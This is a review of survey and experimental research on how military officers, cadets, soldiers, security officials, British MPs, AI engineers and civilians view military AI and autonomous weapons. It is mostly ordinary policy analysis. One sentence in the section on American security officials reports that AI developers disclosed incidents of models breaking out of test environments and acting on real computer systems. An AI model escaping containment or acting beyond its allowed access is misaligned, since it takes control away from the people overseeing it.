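Lushenko has published two accounts of these results. *Trust but verify* (2024), which West Point's Modern War Institute also published, presents them as evidence about whether officers trust AI as a battlefield partner. The 2026 article presents them as evidence about trust in AI for strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis. Both describe an October 2023 survey at the same two colleges with the same nine features and quote the same officers' comments, so they almost certainly use the same survey responses.

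The scenario fits the battlefield reading much better. It describes a technology that army forces adopt during an ongoing war, and it doesn't mention a president, a crisis, or advice about whether to fight. An officer who reads about precision, strikes and civilian casualties will probably picture a drone or a targeting system, while software that advises a war cabinet has no obvious "precision" in this sense.

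Lushenko argues that the findings carry over because senior officers link battles to campaigns and campaigns to the aims of a war, and so probably judge AI by similar standards at every level. That is plausible for a standard such as reliability, but less plausible when AI gives advice about escalation, where mistakes are harder to spot. He suggests that researchers who disagree could add explicitly strategic scenarios to his survey.

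Lushenko had already varied the level of decision in another experiment, which he ran at the same two colleges in the same month. He describes it in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Officers read one of four scenarios, or a baseline version that specified neither the level nor the oversight, and rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from 1 to 5. Lushenko named each of the four combinations of level and oversight.

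| | A person oversees | A machine oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical decisions | "Centaur": people direct machines, for example to destroy an arms cache | "Minotaur": a machine directs soldiers, ships or aircraft in combat |
| Strategic decisions | "Mosaic": AI predicts enemy moves and suggests options | "Singleton": AI shapes the course of the war |

Officers liked the singleton least, trusting it 18.8% less than the baseline technology and supporting it 18.3% less. They trusted the mosaic version 10.5% less than the baseline, though this drop was not statistically significant in one of Lushenko's two tests. So officers seem to care who has the final say on strategy, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

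The minotaur, in which a machine directs people in combat, had the most support of the four, but officers trusted it less than they supported it. Lushenko calls this gap a paradox and a serious problem. He suggests that officers expect such systems to shorten the time between finding a target and hitting it, and that they may feel obliged to embrace a kind of warfare their leaders have already chosen. The Australian National University's *Military and Public Attitudes for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (2026), the announcement of a talk Lushenko gave there, attributes the paradox to perceived benefits and the expectation of human oversight.

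Supporting a military AI system without fully trusting it may be less contradictory than it sounds. Soldiers often use equipment they know is unreliable because the alternative is worse or the enemy has it too. An officer can reasonably want a fast targeting system and still double-check its recommendations. The danger would be if an officer supported buying a system and then had no time to check it.

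Surveys of officers need separate questions about trust and support. The conjoint experiment asked only about trust. It found that full autonomy lowered trust, but this doesn't show that the officers would oppose buying autonomous weapons. Neither experiment shows how officers behave when a machine gives them advice, which the West Point experiment tested with a target identification task.

### Soldiers on exercise

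War college students are far removed from the soldiers who would use these systems in combat. *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports what more than 130 soldiers, most of them American, told the US Army's armaments centre in New Jersey, which develops weapons. The researchers collected answers between December 2023 and September 2024, partly in person after field exercises and partly online. They could gather little information about the respondents, so the results can't be used to compare privates with sergeants or infantry with artillery.

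In the main one of four questionnaires, 88 people wrote answers to 15 open questions about fully autonomous lethal weapons. In another, 140 people rated ten statements about battlefield robots, which were not necessarily armed. The other two were small trials, with 22 and 10 respondents, about how confident an AI would have to be before a soldier acted on its output.

Some soldiers would never use a lethal autonomous weapon, some would accept one if a person supervised it or pulled the trigger, and some would let the AI identify, target and engage by itself. The researchers don't give the share of soldiers who held each view. Soldiers were generally more comfortable with AI for non-lethal tasks, such as surveillance and detecting targets, and civilians in the nine-country survey had the same preference.

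Many of the soldiers' worries would apply to any equipment: battery life, weight, bad weather, lost network connections and breakdowns. They saw the machines as a way to become more lethal, survive more often and do less work, but not as teammates or substitutes for human fighters. They doubted that the systems could adapt when something unexpected happened. They also had requirements specific to AI, wanting the weapon to tell targets from non-targets, report its own status, explain its output and have an emergency stop. Some expected to have to stay close to the machine and watch it carefully, which would cancel some of its benefit.

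In their written answers, the soldiers also wanted AI to be at least 90% accurate in telling friend from foe, and some asked for 100% accuracy in identifying friendly troops and civilians. But when 22 people stated how confident an AI would have to be before they acted, the average was only 70–80%. If the AI's confidence figures were accurate, a soldier who always acted at 75% confidence would be acting on a wrong answer from the AI one time in four.

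The lower figure averages answers about several steps of the kill chain and three kinds of target (a person, a four-legged robot and a vehicle), so it does not mean that soldiers would fire when only 75% sure. Someone might point a camera at a suspicious shape on much weaker evidence than they would need to shoot. With 22 respondents, the exact number matters little. Future surveys should also ask about each step separately, so that searching and striking are not lumped together as "using AI".

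Mezzacappa and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their questions, some of which failed to separate semi-autonomous from fully autonomous weapons. They also think soldiers should answer after using a specific system, instead of speculating about an abstract one. That would improve on nearly every survey in this field, including those of civilians.

### Would Australian cadets deploy beside a robot?

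Researchers have often assumed that military personnel are keener on autonomous weapons than civilians are. Galliott and Wyatt (2020) set out to test this in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. In early 2019 their research group surveyed more than 800 trainee officers from the army, navy and air force at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Nearly all were aged 18 to 24, and about a quarter were women.

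The central question was personal. It asked whether the cadets would be willing to deploy in a team involving robots on a combat mission, and described four levels of autonomy:

1. A human operator controls every function.
2. The robot can carry out some preprogrammed functions independently, under human control.
3. The robot makes preprogrammed decisions about using force in predefined areas.
4. The robot matches common definitions of an autonomous weapon.

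Few cadets objected to deploying with a robot under full human control (3.3% were unwilling or somewhat unwilling) or with one that ran some functions itself (6%). Willingness dropped sharply at the third level of autonomy, where 51.7% were willing or somewhat willing and the share of undecided cadets rose from about 7% to about 17%. At the fourth level, only 13.2% were fully willing.

Galliott and Wyatt conclude that a significant majority of cadets would be unwilling to deploy alongside fully autonomous lethal weapons, but their figures don't quite support this. The share who were unwilling or somewhat unwilling was 41.9% in the navy, 48.2% in the army and 50% in the air force, or about 47% overall when weighted by group size. The overall share exceeds half only if it includes the undecided. Roughly one in eight cadets were fully willing, and the rest were undecided or had mild reservations.

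In a second analysis of the Academy survey, *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems*, Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka reach a quite different conclusion, that Australian cadets are open to working with autonomous systems under the right conditions. Both conclusions can be true, because "autonomous systems" includes the robots at the second level, which almost every cadet accepted.

Galliott and Wyatt's survey cannot show whether soldiers are keener than civilians, because it included no civilians. The nearest figure they cite comes from the campaigners' 2018 poll, in which 59% of Australians opposed autonomous weapons and 16% supported them. Comparing that 59% with the cadets' 47% would suggest that cadets are somewhat less hostile, but the civilians gave their view of a type of weapon, while the cadets said whether they would go into combat next to one. A cadet could approve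 of autonomous weapons in principle and still not want to fight near one. Only putting the same questions to both groups, as Dutch and Georgia Tech researchers did, can settle the matter. The Australian results do show that young officers don't accept every weapon that promises an advantage.

The cadets also rated the importance of 10 possible benefits and 13 possible risks. Between 83% and 89% considered it important that the machines could reduce harm to Australian forces, allies and civilians, but fewer than 12% considered it important to reduce harm to enemy fighters. Only 26.5% considered lower costs important, though defence planners often advertise them.

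Among the risks, over 86% of the cadets considered accurate target identification important, and 83% considered safety important. Loss of human control came next at 75.5%, while 59.4% rated accountability as important. Americans in the drone experiment by Rosendorf and colleagues likewise cared more about errors than about who would be held responsible for them. The cadets may have taken accountability for granted because officers are already responsible for what happens under their command. Galliott and Wyatt were more troubled that the cadets gave little weight to psychological harm and to possible conflicts with the values of their service.

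These ratings are limited because respondents can call everything important without making trade-offs. Most cadets rated most of the items as important or somewhat important. The ratings show which worries cadets rated highest, but not how much accuracy a cadet would give up to protect a platoon.

The survey also predates ChatGPT and the full-scale war in Ukraine, and these cadets are now junior officers. Their successors may answer differently.

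### Finnish staff officers and the human "on the loop"

*Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* (Turunen and Keinonen, 2026) reports a survey of students on the Finnish Defence Forces' general staff officer course in 2023 and 2025. Few surveys return to the same course in a later year. The officers had served for ten to fifteen years, which puts them between cadets and war college students in experience. Altogether 134 replied, or 69% of those invited, a much higher response rate than most surveys of this kind get.

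The officers rated six statements from "fully disagree" to "fully agree", and about two thirds also explained their answers. Three of the statements concern AI:

- An advanced AI could run tightly bounded military operations by itself and even give soldiers orders.
- The use of AI should be limited to routine data collection and monitoring.
- "I could directly rely on the common operational picture generated by an AI system", meaning the shared map of where friendly and enemy forces are.

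The officers had to assume that each use was legal and that other NATO members had already approved something similar. This removed two reasons to object, so their answers probably overstate how readily they would accept such systems in practice.

Turunen and Keinonen conclude that the officers strongly support AI for demanding military tasks as long as a human stays on the loop, but the officers' comments suggest stricter conditions. Many wrote that humans should always have the last word, which would put them in the loop rather than on it, and that a person must be responsible for any use of lethal force. Because the written answers can be read either way, the study is good evidence that Finnish staff officers want human involvement but weak evidence that they would accept a weapon that fires unless someone intervenes.

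Officers responding to the first statement disagreed about what counts as an order. Some thought that when only one course of action is sensible, an AI could issue the order as well as a person. Others would let AI command autonomous systems but not people. Officers were much more positive about AI that plans, models risks and lays out options.

Many soldiers and officers would rely on an AI-generated operational picture if testing had shown that the system worked in practice and if they understood how it worked. Some expected it to make fewer mistakes than a person when combining large amounts of data, but still wanted a human to interpret the result.

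Turunen and Keinonen report a clear change between the two years only on the second statement. By autumn 2025 most respondents wanted the armed forces to use AI as widely as possible and argued that restrictions would give the adversary an advantage. The two courses had different students, so this doesn't mean that individual officers changed their minds. With only 134 people in both courses combined, a few enthusiasts in one class could also account for part of the change. The direction of the change is easy to understand in a country that borders Russia and has watched drones and software spread through the war in Ukraine.

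Finnish and American officers seem to differ on how much the enemy's behaviour matters. The Finns gave Russia's use of AI as a main reason for Finland to use it. Turunen and Keinonen think American officers reason the same way, and Lushenko's four-scenario experiment offers some support, since American officers who believed that other countries' adoption forces America to follow tended to trust the technology more. But in the conjoint experiment, telling officers that China or Russia already had a system didn't raise their trust in it. One way to reconcile the findings is that a rival's progress gives officers a reason to want a weapon but no evidence that it works.

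### Armies that have used these weapons

None of the surveys above reports separate results for Ukrainian, Israeli, Chinese or Indian soldiers. Ukrainian and Israeli soldiers are especially relevant because of their combat experience. According to Lushenko, autonomous weapons have already appeared in the fighting in Ukraine and Gaza. The American, Australian and Finnish answers can't show whether soldiers who have relied on such weapons trust them more than war college students do, because the weapons have kept them alive, or less, because they have seen the weapons fail.

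Lushenko cites a 2025 study of senior British officers by Miron and colleagues as a sign that his findings may hold across countries, since those officers weighed a similar set of factors. But the study was about human augmentation, meaning technology that enhances soldiers themselves, so it is rather indirect support for a claim about trust in AI. He also mentions research on South Korean soldiers' attitudes to AI, but considers it more descriptive than experimental and doesn't think it addresses trust in working with machines.

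His 2026 article calls for tests in other countries, partly because allies who fight together would need to share systems. An American commander may be willing to act on an AI's recommendation that a coalition partner rejects.

### Do cadets, staff officers and future generals want different things?

The best evidence on rank comes from Lushenko's conjoint experiment. He repeated it in November 2023 with nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. The cadets gave more than 4,000 ratings. They read the same kind of scenarios as the war college students had a month earlier, so differences in wording or date can't explain much of the result.

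The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with inaccurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed a lot to the mission. The cadets seem to accept more misidentified targets in return for a better chance of success, and Lushenko doesn't attribute their attitudes to naive optimism.

Experience may explain why cadets tolerate more error than senior officers. Many senior officers have deployed to combat and made decisions about drones, while few cadets have had to live with the consequences of a bad strike. If experience is the reason, the cadets will become more cautious as they are promoted, but if the difference is generational, they will still tolerate more error when they are senior officers. One pair of surveys isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Rank made only a limited difference among the war college students,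 but that group is too narrow to test the effect of experience properly.

Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow examined the assumption that young soldiers will trust AI more in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024). They discuss the findings with the philosopher Adam Henschke in an Army War College podcast, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*. In the podcast, Lushenko says senior officers have learned to support systems they don't trust because their superiors present AI as decisive. He says cadets could be trained to trust and support the minotaur arrangement about as much as they already trust AI in strategic decisions. Their trust therefore seems to depend on training as well as on having grown up with computers.

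Sparrow warns against deferring to young people on the grounds that they know the technology best. People who grow up with a technology may understand it better, or they may no longer notice what is wrong with it.

The cadets' greater trust also runs against the age pattern among civilians. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, the youngest adults were the most opposed to AI that selects targets, and most university cadets in 2023 belonged to the same generation. The two surveys used different questions more than two years apart, so they don't measure how far cadets differ from other young people, but they make it risky to explain the cadets' answers by age alone.

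The other groups are harder to compare because each survey asked about different things. Finnish staff officers wanted help with planning and a reliable picture of the battlefield, both of which are part of their daily work. The soldiers at the American exercises wanted long-lasting batteries and a way to stop the machine. War college officers gave weight to civilian casualties, regulation and the success of the mission, but Lushenko had chosen those features for them to consider. No survey here gave all three groups the same list of options, so some of the apparent differences between ranks may come from how the questionnaires were written.

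Almost all of the groups wanted a person involved when a machine uses force, but they differed in how much error they would tolerate, and American cadets tolerated the most. Today's colonels are stricter, and they will write most of the rules and requirements for the systems those cadets will command as lieutenants and captains.

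## What do defence officials and AI engineers accept?

Civilian officials write the policy and sign the contracts for the weapons that officers ask for, and engineers decide whether to build them. In the main survey of American security officials and experts, almost everyone wanted a person to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but only 56% would ban lethal attacks that no person has authorised. Most engineers who answered surveys were willing to do some military work but were uncomfortable with machines that kill without human supervision.

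There is much less evidence on defence officials and AI engineers than on soldiers or civilians. Apart from a Georgia Tech survey that included some policymakers, it comes mainly from one survey of people in the researchers' professional networks, one experiment with British members of parliament, and a few surveys of engineers. Two of the engineer surveys had response rates of about 1%.

### What would American security officials rule out?

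*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers that 111 people gave the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, between April and July 2026. Of the 111, 87% had worked for the US government, and half of that group had served at least ten years. They included former under secretaries and retired generals. Only about 45 had worked for the Department of Defense, and the published results don't separate their answers from those of diplomats, congressional staff or academics.

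The researchers offered a list of "red lines", or prohibitions meant to prevent escalation or large-scale harm, and asked which ones respondents would propose.

| Red line | Share proposing it |
|---|---|
| Only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI must not control nuclear command and communications by itself | 89% |
| AI must not start military actions that could escalate between states | 70% |
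| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| AI must not escalate operations by itself | 65% |
| No lethal autonomy without human authorisation | 56% |
| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

The 56% is lower than the 79% of Americans who told pollsters in February 2026 that a human should always make the final decision on lethal force, but the questions differ too much to show that officials are more permissive. An official could want a person to approve every American strike and still not propose a ban, perhaps because Russia might ignore it or because it could rule out a ship's missile defences. Respondents may also have left an item unticked because they had no firm view on it.

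Respondents worried most that military AI would accelerate operations beyond commanders' control, which 62% put among their top three concerns. Lethal weapons that strike without authorisation had the next-highest average score. Respondents saw the biggest opportunities in cyber defence (73%) and intelligence analysis (61%). Soldiers and civilians also preferred AI that handles information to AI that attacks.

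Respondents were warier of AI in nuclear command. Of the 42 people who answered the optional questions on nuclear weapons, half thought the risks of adding AI to nuclear command and communications outweighed the benefits, and 21% were positive. They trusted current AI somewhat with protective functions during a nuclear crisis but very little with command authority. Their most common fears were faulty recommendations and automation bias under time pressure.

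These results probably make officials look more cautious than they are. The researchers recruited through professional networks and respondents' suggestions, and acknowledge that the sample probably overrepresents people interested in AI risk. The survey also had support from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit behind a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Unlike former officials, the people now signing contracts work under the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which treats moving too slowly as a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its makers intend.

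Respondents may be more cautious now, because the survey closed on 15 July 2026, days before AI developers began disclosing incidents in which their models had broken out of test environments and acted on real computer systems.

*Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2020) describes a study by RAND, a nonprofit research institute, for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted to know whether ethical limits might put the United States at a disadvantage. The researchers interviewed 24 experts in 2017 and 2018 and counted how often they mentioned each benefit and risk. The counts show which benefits and risks the experts had in mind, but not which uses of AI they would permit.

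The RAND team asked the public pairs of questions that differed in one respect. They asked whether the military could ethically use missiles that find and destroy targets by themselves, with and without human authorisation. They also asked about using autonomous weapons to avoid losing a battle, when the enemy had such weapons and when it didn't. Unlike a list of red lines, similar pairs put to officials would show whether their objections depend on human approval or on what the enemy does.

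### British MPs and an automated nuclear threat

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) ran an experiment with 117 of the 650 members of the House of Commons to learn how people respond when an enemy gives a computer the power to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union came close to this with Dead Hand, a system that could pass launch authority to an officer in a bunker if it detected a nuclear explosion and lost contact with the leadership.

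In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or another European country if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops in Estonia. In one of two versions, Putin also announces that an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect such an attack, and British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has switched it on.

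The theory behind the experiment is that people may dismiss a human leader's threat as a bluff, because carrying it out would invite a nuclear reply. A computer would follow its programming even if doing so was suicidal. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to a game of chicken in which one driver throws the steering wheel out of the car.

The polling firm YouGov showed each MP both versions in October 2024. MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing Putin's line when the threat was automatic. But in both versions, they put the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line at about 39%, and they didn't expect significantly more accidents from the automatic system.

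The British public found the automatic system more alarming. In a 2023 experiment with 800 people, it raised the average estimate of the chance that Russia would carry out its threat by 12 points, and the estimate for an accidental launch by 13. Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people in 2024, using the milder wording that they later used with the MPs. Nearly all the results replicated, but the drop in support for crossing the line was no longer statistically significant.

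The results do not establish that MPs are more relaxed than voters about automation, because each MP saw both versions while each member of the public saw only one, and a sample of 117 could miss a modest difference. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that policymakers may have more faith in the testing a country would do before switching on such a system, but this seems doubtful when the country is Russia. They also suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimates when a computer made the decision, or thought voters would forgive them for backing down from something so unusual. Either would explain why MPs became more cautious without raising their estimate of the danger.

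The experiment did not ask whether MPs would let a British computer launch weapons. If legislators back down more readily from automatic threats, a hostile government has a reason to automate its threats.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that in July 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a ban on AI making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee left out a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well. Like the surveyed officials, the senators agreed more easily about the final decision than about the steps before it, though committee votes, unlike survey answers, also reflect bargaining.

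### Would engineers build it?

The Pentagon can't develop military AI without commercial engineers. Most AI talent and investment is now in software companies that earn most of their money from customers other than the Pentagon, according to RAND's *Comparing the Organizational Cultures of the Department of Defense and Silicon Valley*. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on the Pentagon's Project Maven, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Maven continued without Google, so the Pentagon can lose a supplier when engineers refuse to work on a programme without having to end the programme.

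The Pentagon then funded a RAND survey to find out how widespread such objections were. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies* lists two of the department's offices as funders, and RAND published the results in *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Between December 2020 and April 2021, RAND surveyed 1,178 people in three groups: staff at major Silicon Valley companies, staff at defence contractors, and software engineers who had graduated from top computer science universities.

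RAND's survey described various ways the American military might use AI, and respondents were divided over those involving lethal force, little human oversight, soldiers further from the battlefield, or more destruction. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, which compares the RAND survey with an earlier one, reports that engineers were overwhelmingly comfortable with AI that audits accounts, helps after natural disasters or plans battlefield supply. They felt the same about AI that uses force to intercept unmanned weapons, so force alone was not what bothered them.

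However, 71% of respondents were uncomfortable with AI that uses lethal force unsupervised. There was also significant concern about AI that recommends lethal force but leaves the decision to a person, which is close to what targeting software such as Maven already does.

iHLS's *AI for Military Uses* reports that RAND concluded there is no unbridgeable divide between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon. About a third of the staff RAND surveyed at three Silicon Valley companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. This is compatible with the 71% figure, which covers only lethal force without supervision and includes all the groups.

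Nearly 90% of respondents thought military force was justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies against aggression, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site about government contracting, so pacifism doesn't explain the discomfort. More than three quarters of each group saw Russia and China as serious threats. The groups differed sharply in military experience. Almost 20% of the engineers at defence contractors had served in the armed forces, compared with under 2% of those in Silicon Valley. If contractors' staff are more comfortable with weapons, it could be because of their employer, their military service, or the kind of person who takes such a job.

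In CSET's 2019 survey of 164 professionals with AI skills, 38% felt positive about working on Pentagon projects, 39% neutral and 24% negative. In an experiment within the survey, respondents were more comfortable with humanitarian projects than battlefield ones. Causing harm was chosen by 59% as the most convincing reason to refuse Pentagon money. CSET argues that its question about willingness to work comes closer to measuring behaviour than RAND's question about comfort. But respondents can say they would take a job without having to take it, so both surveys mostly measure attitudes.

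The low response rates are a larger problem. RAND's was 1.1% and CSET's was 1.4%, so engineers who dislike the Pentagon could be under- or over-represented. The breakdown by use is probably more reliable than the totals, because the same people accepted some uses and rejected others.

### Machine learning researchers in 2019

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, got a higher response rate, 17%. In September and October 2019 they emailed 3,030 researchers from around the world who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 completed at least part of the survey. Each rated their support for other researchers in their country doing two of three kinds of military work, from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

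| Kind of work | Average rating | Strongly opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −1.3 | 58% |
| Surveillance tools for intelligence agencies | −0.3 | 20% |
| Military logistics | 0.5 | 6% |

Zhang and colleagues then asked opponents of work on lethal autonomous weapons what they would do if their own organisation took it on. Of these, 75% said they would avoid the project and 42% said they would resign or threaten to. The latter group makes up 31% of all respondents, which implies that roughly three quarters of the sample opposed the work at least somewhat. Fewer people would presumably resign in practice than say so in a survey, but losing even a tenth of its researchers over one contract would still matter to a laboratory.

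The researchers also had little confidence in armed forces. Those working in the United States rated their trust in the American military to shape AI in the public interest at 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 3. The American public rated it 1.56 in a similar 2018 survey, but trusted the United Nations less than the researchers did (1.06 against 1.74). An engineer's objection to a weapon may therefore come partly from distrust of the military that owns it.

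The researchers gave these answers seven years ago, a year after the Google petition and before ChatGPT or Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Respondents were also more likely than non-respondents to work in universities. Attitudes inside today's AI companies could be quite different.

Newer surveys of AI researchers mostly ask about other subjects. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a survey of 2,778 published researchers on the future of AI and a 2026 MIT-led study in which 272 experts ranked AI risks. The MIT panel named national security among the three sectors most vulnerable to AI, but an expert can think military AI is dangerous and still want to help build it safely.

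More than 1,000 AI company staff signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development, but the letter was not about weapons, and the signatures are not evidence of what colleagues who didn't sign think. Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its model for fully autonomous weapons was a company decision and does not show how many of its engineers agreed.

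## How large is the gap when soldiers and civilians answer the same questions?

Georgia Tech researchers asked people with and without military experience the same questions about armed robots. The military group was 12 percentage points more willing to accept an autonomous robot, but it was also 7 points more willing to accept a human soldier in the same jobs, so only about 5 points of the gap concern autonomy. Two American polls that give separate figures for military respondents have conflicting results on which group is more hostile to autonomous weapons. In two Dutch experiments, defence ministry staff seemed at least as wary of these weapons as civilians were. Most of these samples are small, and none represents both groups well.

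### Soldiers, controlled robots and autonomous robots

*Lethality and Autonomous Systems* (Moshkina and Arkin, 2007) reports 430 usable responses to an online survey about what people would accept from armed robots. The survey was part of roboticist Ronald Arkin's project to develop software that would keep such robots within the laws of war, funded by the US Army Research Office. Of the respondents, 127 had military experience, 69 had made policy, 234 had done robotics research, and 116 had done none of these and were counted as the general public. The numbers add up to more than 430 because some people belonged to several groups.

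The survey asked about a human soldier, a robot controlled by a soldier, and an autonomous robot. The soldier makes all the controlled robot's decisions, including whether to use lethal force, while the autonomous robot makes its own. Respondents said whether they agreed with using each of the three for reconnaissance, sentry duty, guarding prisoners, rescuing hostages, crowd control and direct combat, and whether each could take human life in open warfare or covert operations, at home or abroad. The researchers told them to assume that an autonomous robot would operate under the same rules of engagement as a soldier, which removed one common objection to such weapons.

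The table gives the percentage who agreed, with the military group first and the public second. The gap is in brackets.

| Task | Human soldier | Robot a soldier controls | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the six roles | 87 v 80 (7) | 79 v 70 (9) | 55 v 43 (12) |
| Reconnaissance | 92 v 84 (8) | 92 v 91 (1) | 85 v 77 (8) |
| Crowd control | 78 v 73 (5) | 61 v 49 (12) | 32 v 21 (11) |
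| Taking life, average of four situations | 79 v 64 (15) | 70 v 49 (21) | 44 v 25 (19) |
| Taking life in covert operations at home | 68 v 56 (12) | 58 v 36 (22) | 29 v 15 (14) |

Both groups liked the autonomous robot least in all six roles. On average, replacing a human soldier with an autonomous robot cut acceptance by 32 points among the military and 37 points among the public. The robot's autonomy affected acceptance much more than whether the respondent had served.

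The policymakers were more accepting than either group. On average, 62% of them accepted the autonomous robot in the six roles, and 45% accepted it taking life. But only 69 policymakers took part, and few were legislators. The researchers emailed 268 state legislators in Georgia and Oregon and got 13 replies.

### How much of the gap is about autonomy?

The gap of 12 points on autonomous robots is the figure people are likely to quote, but it mixes two things. People with military experience are more comfortable with armed force in general, as their answers about human soldiers show. Subtracting that difference leaves the part specific to autonomy:

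gap on autonomous robots − gap on human soldiers = 12 − 7 = 5 points

The same subtraction gives 4 points for taking life, 2 for covert operations at home and none for reconnaissance. On taking life, the gap in the survey's averages is widest (21 points) for the robot that a soldier controls. If the gap came mainly from soldiers being keener on machine decisions, it should have been widest for the autonomous robot.

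Even the remaining 5 points depend on how the gap is measured. Percentages have less room to differ when nearly everyone agrees, as they did about human soldiers. Odds avoid some of this problem. Among the military, 87 people accepted the human soldier for every 13 who didn't, or odds of 6.7 to 1. The public's odds were 4 to 1, so the military's were about 1.7 times as high. For the autonomous robot, the military's odds were about 1.6 times the public's. By this measure, the military group was more accepting of both by about the same factor.

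Chance could also account for much of the gap. Treating the 55% and 43% as simple proportions gives:

standard error = √(0.55 × 0.45 / 127 + 0.43 × 0.57 / 116) ≈ 0.064

The 95% interval runs from roughly zero to 24 points. This is probably a little too wide, because each percentage averages several answers per person and so varies less than a single yes-or-no answer would. The 19-point gap on taking life has an interval of about 7 to 31 points and is unlikely to be due to chance. For the 5 points specific to autonomy, the margin is at least 12 points each way if the answers are treated as single yes-or-no choices. The true figure could easily be zero, or the public could be more in favor than soldiers.

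These intervals account only for random sampling error, and the Georgia Tech sample was not random. Moshkina and Arkin advertised in robotics newsletters, at conferences, in online discussion groups and through the press, including the *Economist* and *Military History Magazine*. People had to request a link to take part. Of those who completed the survey, 89% were men and 95% felt positive about technology. The researchers say that, except for the roboticists, their data give only a broad picture.

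The groups also overlapped. About 27% of the 234 roboticists, or some 63 people, had military experience, so roughly half of the "military" group also did robotics research. But an interest in robots is a poor explanation for the gap between the military and the public on whether an autonomous robot could take life, because roboticists (31%) were closer to the public (25%) than to the military (44%).

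Another 87 people started the survey but answered too little of it for the researchers to use. Of these, 43% stopped when the questions about acceptable uses of soldiers and robots began, and Moshkina and Arkin suspect that the subject made them uncomfortable. If so, the survey overstates acceptance. The effect on the gap between soldiers and civilians is unknown because it depends on which group had more people give up.

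### Blame and disobedience

The survey also asked who would be responsible if a soldier or robot killed someone by mistake. For an autonomous robot, 79% of the public and 71% of the military group held senior commanders significantly responsible. For the robot's designer, the shares were 75% and 72%.

Military respondents tended to assign less blame. When a human soldier made the mistake, 80% of them held the soldier significantly responsible, compared with 87% of the public. The gap between the two groups over commanders' responsibility was nearly the same for a soldier's error (7 points) as for an autonomous robot's (8 points). The groups differed most over the autonomous robot itself, which 45% of the public but only 33% of the military group would hold significantly responsible for a lethal error.

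In the military group, 60% agreed that a robot could refuse an unethical order from a human, compared with about 65% of the public. Policymakers were the least likely to agree, at 49%. The military group's answer is less surprising given that soldiers learn to refuse unlawful orders as well as to obey lawful ones. UMass Amherst (2025) reports that 80% of 818 active-duty American service members understood that they had a duty to uphold the Constitution and humanitarian law even against orders.

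Moshkina and Arkin infer that people may care more about a robot behaving ethically than about a human controlling it. The answers don't justify that inference. Someone could easily want a robot that declines to fire but reject one that fires on its own initiative, because the first makes a lethal mistake less likely and the second makes one more likely.

The groups differed about as much on other questions as on the one about autonomous robots. The public was more likely to want robots held to a higher ethical standard than human soldiers (70% against 58%) and to expect robots to make wars easier to start (74% against 62%). The military group was more likely to think that robots would save civilian lives (61% against 50%). These questions had no version about human soldiers, so there is no baseline to subtract from the gaps. General confidence in the armed forces could explain the gaps as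 well as confidence in robots could.

### A drone strike near Mosul

*Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum, 2019) reports two experiments, one on staff of the Dutch defence ministry and the other on civilians recruited online. The researchers described a single attack and varied who had made the decision, rather than asking what people would accept in principle.

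In the story, a military convoy is taking supplies to a camp near Mosul, Iraq, with an armed drone overhead. The drone spots a vehicle approaching at high speed. Four people inside have what look like large weapons, and the driver is a known insurgent. The drone attacks and kills all four, along with five children who were playing near the road.

Some respondents read that the drone was human-operated, others that it was autonomous, and the rest that it was autonomous and weighed up several options before deciding to attack. Everything else in the scenario was the same, including the deaths of children. Respondents then rated nine statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree), such as "The drone is to blame for the action" and "The actions of the drone worry me".

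The table gives the average scores for four of those statements. Where the averages for the two autonomous versions differed, the table shows both as a range.

| Statement about | Ministry staff, human-operated | Ministry staff, autonomous | Online civilians, human-operated | Online civilians, autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the drone's future actions | 41 | 30 | 43 | 40–42 |
| Blame on the drone | 23 | 15–18 | 29 | 49–50 |
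| Respect for human dignity | 36 | 24–28 | 29 | 31 |
| Anxiety | 53 | 67–72 | 58 | 66–70 |

Both samples were more anxious about the autonomous drone than the human-operated one, and less supportive of the military using it. The ministry staff also trusted the autonomous drone less and thought it showed less respect for human dignity, while the civilians rated the two drones almost the same on both points. If anything, the ministry staff reacted more strongly against autonomy than the civilians did.

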